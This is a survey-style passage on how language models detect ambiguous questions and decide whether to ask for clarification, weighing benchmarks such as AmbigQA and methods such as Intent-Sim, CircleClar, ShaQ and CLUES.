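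Other research suggests that the two kinds of doubt can be told apart. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its epistemic score tracked a model's errors, while its aleatoric score tracked disagreement between human annotators, though only on datasets with labels for that disagreement. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), hidden-state probes trained on artificially created gaps in a model's knowledge beat an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 8 for probes trained on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that recognizing an unclear question and recognizing a missing fact are separate skills.

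These results are compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues, which applies only to scores based on the model's answers alone. The more successful attempts to separate the two kinds of doubt add other information, such as clarified questions or human labels. Both of the image classifiers' estimates came from the same set of predictions, with no such information added.

Much of the dispute is about the word "reducible", which is unclear unless one specifies whether more knowledge or an answer from the user would reduce the uncertainty. Classifying uncertainty by what would reduce it avoids the conflict between definitions and is closer to what a model has to decide.

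## Tests of whether models notice ambiguity and ask

To respond well to the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model needs several abilities:

- detecting that the question has more than one reading
- listing the readings, in this case the 1967 and 2016 films
- judging whether the difference matters
- choosing whether to ask, answer every reading, guess openly or abstain

The difference wouldn't matter if the same actor had voiced the snake in both films. It also matters less when one reading is much more likely than the others. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the example "She's from Boston", which hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. A model that guesses openly names the film along with the actor, so the user can see what it assumed. Most tests cover only one or two of these abilities, so a model can score well on a test and still handle the snake question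 badly.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Researchers classify ambiguity in different ways. The telescope sentence below is a textbook example, and the other examples come from papers on how models handle unclear requests.

| Kind | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "There, on the trunk." | Part of a car or a large chest |
| Sentence structure | "She saw the man with the telescope." | Who had the telescope |
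| Reference | "When did he land on the moon?" | Who "he" is |
| Shared name | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 film |
| Time | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | Which tournament |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK |
| Level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
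| Missing detail | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." | What she likes |

*CLAMBER* (2024) has about 12,000 requests that cover most of these kinds of ambiguity. Zhang, Qin and colleagues left out ambiguous sentence structure because they considered it uncommon in searches for information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) groups it with word sense and translation, so the results can't show how models handle ambiguous sentence structure alone.

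Most of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, the set of annotated search queries, are of two kinds. In a sample that Zhang and Choi sorted by hand, 48% had an unclear word or name, and another 44% had several right answers, such as "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" A model can answer that by listing three years, without needing to ask anything.

*CLAMBER* also includes requests that mention something unfamiliar, such as "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast". No such product exists, so it is sensible to ask what the user meant, but the request doesn't have two readings. A test that counts it as ambiguous partly measures whether a model spots false premises.

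### Detecting ambiguity

The early results were poor. Zhang, Qin and colleagues asked five chat models from 2022 and 2023 whether requests were ambiguous. ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than chance. The smaller models called most requests ambiguous, including the clear ones. On questions with unclear pronouns, three of the five models gave the same answer almost every time.

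The models also had trouble writing good clarifying questions. Human judges found only about half of ChatGPT's questions helpful. When a request lacked a detail, the most common mistake was asking about the wrong detail.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tests indirectly whether models notice ambiguity, by asking them whether one sentence follows from another. For example, saying that a cake was so dry that it was like eating sand may or may not imply that it was inedible, because the comparison may be an exaggeration. A model has to give every answer that some reading supports. The best of several specially trained models gave exactly the right set of answers for only 43.6% of the sentence pairs.

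Detection scores also depend on whether the labels are correct. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA are not. For example, the annotators had split "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" into separate questions about different years, although "latest" has one meaning. A model that correctly called this question clear would be marked wrong.

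### Recognition without asking

Su and Cardie compared whether models recognise ambiguity with whether they ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled "ambiguous". In one condition, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they answered each question, and GPT-5 nano checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the models.

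| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

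GPT-4.1 classified three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on almost none of them. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate and even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but don't show it. They suspect that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them more useful.

The evidence that models rarely ask for clarification is much stronger than the evidence that they can identify when they should. On AmbigQA, GPT-4.1 called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. For the ten models, the average of accuracy on ambiguous questions and accuracy on clear questions ranged from 51% to 62%. Some of the clear questions that models called ambiguous may be mislabeled in AmbigQA, but probably not most of them.

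The scoring also leaves out good replies that aren't questions. It would count a model that named both the 1967 and 2016 actors as having simply answered. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write long research reports, uses a better scheme with a separate category for stating an assumption and then proceeding. Su and Cardie also tested models that are well behind current ones, so the exact rates may be out of date.

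People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person tells another what to build. The builders almost never asked about unclear phrases such as "the same thing" and acted on their own interpretation. A language model given such instructions did ask. In one case, the human builder went ahead without asking and then discovered that much of the work had to be mirrored.

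### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that the likeliest reading has probability $p$, a clarifying question costs the user $c$, and a wrong guess costs $w$. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better than guessing when

$$(1-p)\,w > c.$$

Suppose a model loses 1 point for asking a question and 3 points for guessing wrong. If users are equally likely to mean either *Jungle Book* film, guessing loses 1.5 points on average, so the model should ask. If 80% mean the remake, guessing the remake loses only 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. An agent about to delete files might lose 100 points for a wrong guess, so it should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. In the film example, the model can name both actors in one short sentence, which is probably better than asking or guessing. Asking is most useful when each answer would be long or an action is hard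 to undo.

Asking is less worthwhile if the model can't tell which questions are ambiguous. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions have two equally likely readings and the other 800 are clear. A model that never asks for clarification would make 100 wrong guesses, for a penalty of 300 points. If it asked whenever GPT-4.1 would call a question ambiguous, it would ask 151 useful clarifying questions and about 414 needless ones. Including wrong guesses on the ambiguous questions it missed, its penalty would be about 639 points. Asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong guess were more than about 7.5 times the penalty for a clarifying question. Until models get better at detecting ambiguity, the reluctance to ask that Su and Cardie criticise may therefore be reasonable for a chatbot that mostly receives clear questions.

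The idea of weighing a question's benefits against its drawbacks long predates chatbots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's principles for software assistants and to research on learning people's preferences, where a question's value is the improvement its answer makes possible.

### Estimating how many readings are plausible

Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, tries to estimate how evenly users divide between readings:

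1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A program groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

When given the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards or nominations. The user meant awards in 80% of the simulated replies, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Unlike semantic entropy, this entropy measures how much users' possible intentions vary, so gaps in the model's knowledge affect it less.

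Zhang and Choi tested methods for identifying which inputs benefit from clarification. If a system can ask about only 10% of inputs, choosing them at random gives 10% of the improvement from asking every time. Choosing them with Intent-Sim gave 24% of that improvement with a small Llama 2 model on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 17% with GPT-3 on AmbigQA, the same as semantic entropy. Intent-Sim's AUROC was the best of four methods in four of six settings, but ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. The method also relies on the model to simulate its users, so a model that always defaults to the remake may simulate only users who want the remake.

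Their results also show that clarification mainly helps people who meant something less common, since a guess usually matches a common reading. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 52% to 62% when they drew readings in roughly the proportions that annotators had assumed, and from 23% to 41% when they gave every reading equal weight.

### Training on simulated future turns

Human raters normally compare single replies, and a direct answer looks more complete than a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge the reply after the conversation has continued. For each interpretation of the request, a simulated user answers the model's question, and the model then gives its final answer. The question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted.

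Suppose two users ask who voices the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one meaning the 1967 film and the other the 2016 film. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies only the second user. Asking "Do you mean the 1967 or the 2016 film?" lets the model satisfy both, provided that it knows both casts. If a clarifying question still leads to only one satisfied user, it ties with the direct answer, and the method prefers the direct answer. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely.

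The table shows F1 scores on AmbigQA. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of all the right answers that the model gives).

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, further training on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
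| Always asks, further training on simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated future turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulated turns clearly produced better questions but were less successful at teaching models when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It beat random choices by a wider margin, 62% to 55%, at answering directly when a question was clear and its answer would be right.

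Always asking also raised Llama 3's score on clear questions, from 31 to 43. Zhang, Knox and Choi think that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even without ambiguity. Another explanation is that GPT-4, which played the user in the test, knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but hints could remain. Real users presumably don't know the answers to their own questions, so they would be less helpful.

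Newer methods more directly train models to decide when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. Their training rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A separate reward encourages the model to ask only when a request is labelled "ambiguous". Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest earlier method, which used a larger model, across three benchmarks.

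*CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. The second figure is needed because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. These results are much better than those on AmbigQA, perhaps because it is easier to notice that an instruction lacks a requirement than that two films share a title.

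### Ambiguity in the world and within a model's knowledge

A clarifying question is of little use if the model can answer only one reading. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity from model ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of right answers that a question $x$ allows, which form the set $W(x)$. Model ambiguity counts only the right answers available to a particular model:

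$$M(x) = \{\,y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}.$$

In practice, they ignore answers with negligible probability. For the question about the snake, $W(x)$ contains Holloway and Johansson. If a model has information only about the remake, $M(x)$ contains only Johansson, although the question is still ambiguous.

To estimate $M(x)$, they first set three conditions on clarifications:

- **Uniqueness:** a clarification has exactly one right answer. Naming the 1967 film achieves this.
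- **Faithfulness:** that answer is also a right answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear but fails this condition.
- **Answer equivalence:** clarifications with the same answer count as the same, whatever their wording.

If every right answer has at least one clarification, each answer matches exactly one group of clarifications. Two films with the same voice actor would count as one reading, which makes sense if the user only wants a name. But the conditions also allow unrelated questions. "Who played Charlotte in *Lost in Translation*?" has one right answer, Scarlett Johansson, so it would count as a valid clarification of the snake question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but say it doesn't happen in practice, because their method writes each clarification from the original question.

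Their method, CircleClar, goes from an answer to a clarification and back:

1. The model lists all plausible answers, six times over, and a program merges the lists.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it.
3. The model answers the clarified question ten times. The program keeps the original answer if it is the most common one and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

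Suppose the first list includes Sebastian Cabot, who voiced the panther. The model might then write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" and answer "Sterling Holloway", so the program would drop Cabot. If the model answered "Sebastian Cabot" again, the program would incorrectly keep him on the list.

Tang and colleagues tested four models on AmbigQA, on a corrected set of 100 questions and on ambiguous database requests. CircleClar had the best F1 for recovering $M(x)$ in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three with GPT-5.5, the strongest model. On the corrected questions, CircleClar scored 74 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 64 for the clarification method by Hou and colleagues, but with GPT-5.5 it scored 69, compared with 78. Tang and colleagues tuned their version of Hou and colleagues' method for each model and dataset, which gave it an advantage.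 A larger model also lists fewer invalid answers, so checking its answers helps less.

The model abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks for clarification if two or more remain. This rule chose the right response more often than the alternatives in most settings. Just telling a model to follow the rule brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify when necessary. But the test favours CircleClar, because Tang and colleagues derived the correct responses from the same rule and built the reference sets with a stricter form of the same check.

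The rule also seems wrong for some users. A model might recognise that there are two *Jungle Book* films but be able to name the cast of only the remake. CircleClar would find one answer and give it, which could mislead someone who meant the cartoon. Saying "In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson" would avoid the problem. Tang and colleagues note that $M(x)$ leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer.

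### Finding the unclear words

In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) try to identify which words a user should clarify. In one example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the model has to determine whether he went there to make a deposit. He could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank.

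Their method, ShaQ, finds the unclear phrases, writes possible meanings for each, and has a model answer under every combination. Let $v$ be the reduction in entropy from clarifying a set of phrases. With two phrases, the share of the uncertainty that belongs to the first is its Shapley value, its average contribution over both orders of clarification:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

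Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. The entropy is 0.56 nats. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.22 nats, and clarifying the other then removes the remaining 0.35. Each phrase's share is the average of these two reductions, 0.28, and the shares add up to the total. If each phrase's share were only what it contributes when clarified last, the two shares would add up to 0.69, more than the total entropy. A phrase gets no share if its meaning never changes the answer, so the method also helps judge whether a difference in meaning matters.

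With GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ detected ambiguity in sentence pairs like the one about the cake with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for the method by Hou and colleagues. On AmbigQA, ShaQ had no advantage (0.64 compared with 0.65), possibly because many search queries have only one unclear phrase. When another language model played a user revising unclear questions, it changed slightly fewer words with ShaQ's hints, about 5.5 compared with 6.5 to 7.5 for other methods.

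Lee and colleagues also applied ShaQ to practice interviews in which doctors played both doctor and patient. It marked "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in the phlegm. This is encouraging, but a few chosen examples can't show how often ShaQ marks phrases that no doctor would ask about.

### Differing readings and unstable answers

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, studied a system that turns questions about medical records into database queries. The question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to patients' current age or their age at diagnosis, and a query based on either reading would return a plausible number.

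The CLUES method generates several interpretations of a question and three queries for each. The ambiguity score measures how much the interpretations differ. The instability score measures how much the answers vary once the interpretation is fixed. Calculating the instability score by subtracting one entropy from another gave impossible negative values in 37% to 60% of cases, so CLUES instead removes the part of the similarity between answers that the interpretations explain.

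When the correct interpretations were known in advance, the instability score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the overall spread of answers. In a test closer to real use, where the system had to write the interpretations itself, the figures were 0.65 and 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main benefit of two scores is that they suggest different actions:

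| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested action | Error rate in the realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Clarify the question | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Review the generated query | 3.8% |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 8.9% |

About a quarter of the questions scored high on both measures, and these accounted for 51% of the errors, so reviewing them first would be efficient. The case for asking clarifying questions is weaker, because questions with only high ambiguity produced just 18 errors in 548 answers. A system that always asked about them would need about 30 clarifying questions to prevent one error, which might be worthwhile for a published medical study but not for a quick exploratory search. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi also set the boundary between low and high at the median, so half of all questions count as highly ambiguous however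 clear they are.

The system writes out the most plausible interpretation in full, including details such as age at first diagnosis, and the user can check or edit it before the query runs. It does this instead of interrupting users with questions, because frequent questions are tiring. This form of open guessing suits experts who can recognise a wrong assumption.

### Longer tasks and real users

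Most of these tests use short factual questions, and when the model can ask a clarifying question, another model usually plays the user. Real users may ignore a clarifying question, misunderstand it or not know the answer. Short test questions also make asking look more useful than it is, because a model could often list two or three answers in less time than the user would need to reply.

Agents face harder choices because they can ask several times during a task. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents writing database queries often stopped asking before settling every ambiguity. Making them ask a fixed number of questions recovered much of the lost accuracy, but some of the extra questions were unimportant, and the user couldn't answer others.

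*AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents under different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The rate at which agents asked questions varied about twice as much between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) as between models (3.9 points). A low rate may therefore reflect an agent's instructions more than the model's ability to notice ambiguity.

The benchmark also separates missing information from ambiguous information. When the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 12.5 points less often if information was missing than if it was ambiguous. After accounting for the estimated effect of answering their questions, they succeeded 5 points more often if it was missing. Missing information may therefore reduce success more when an agent guesses, but it is also easier to fix by asking.
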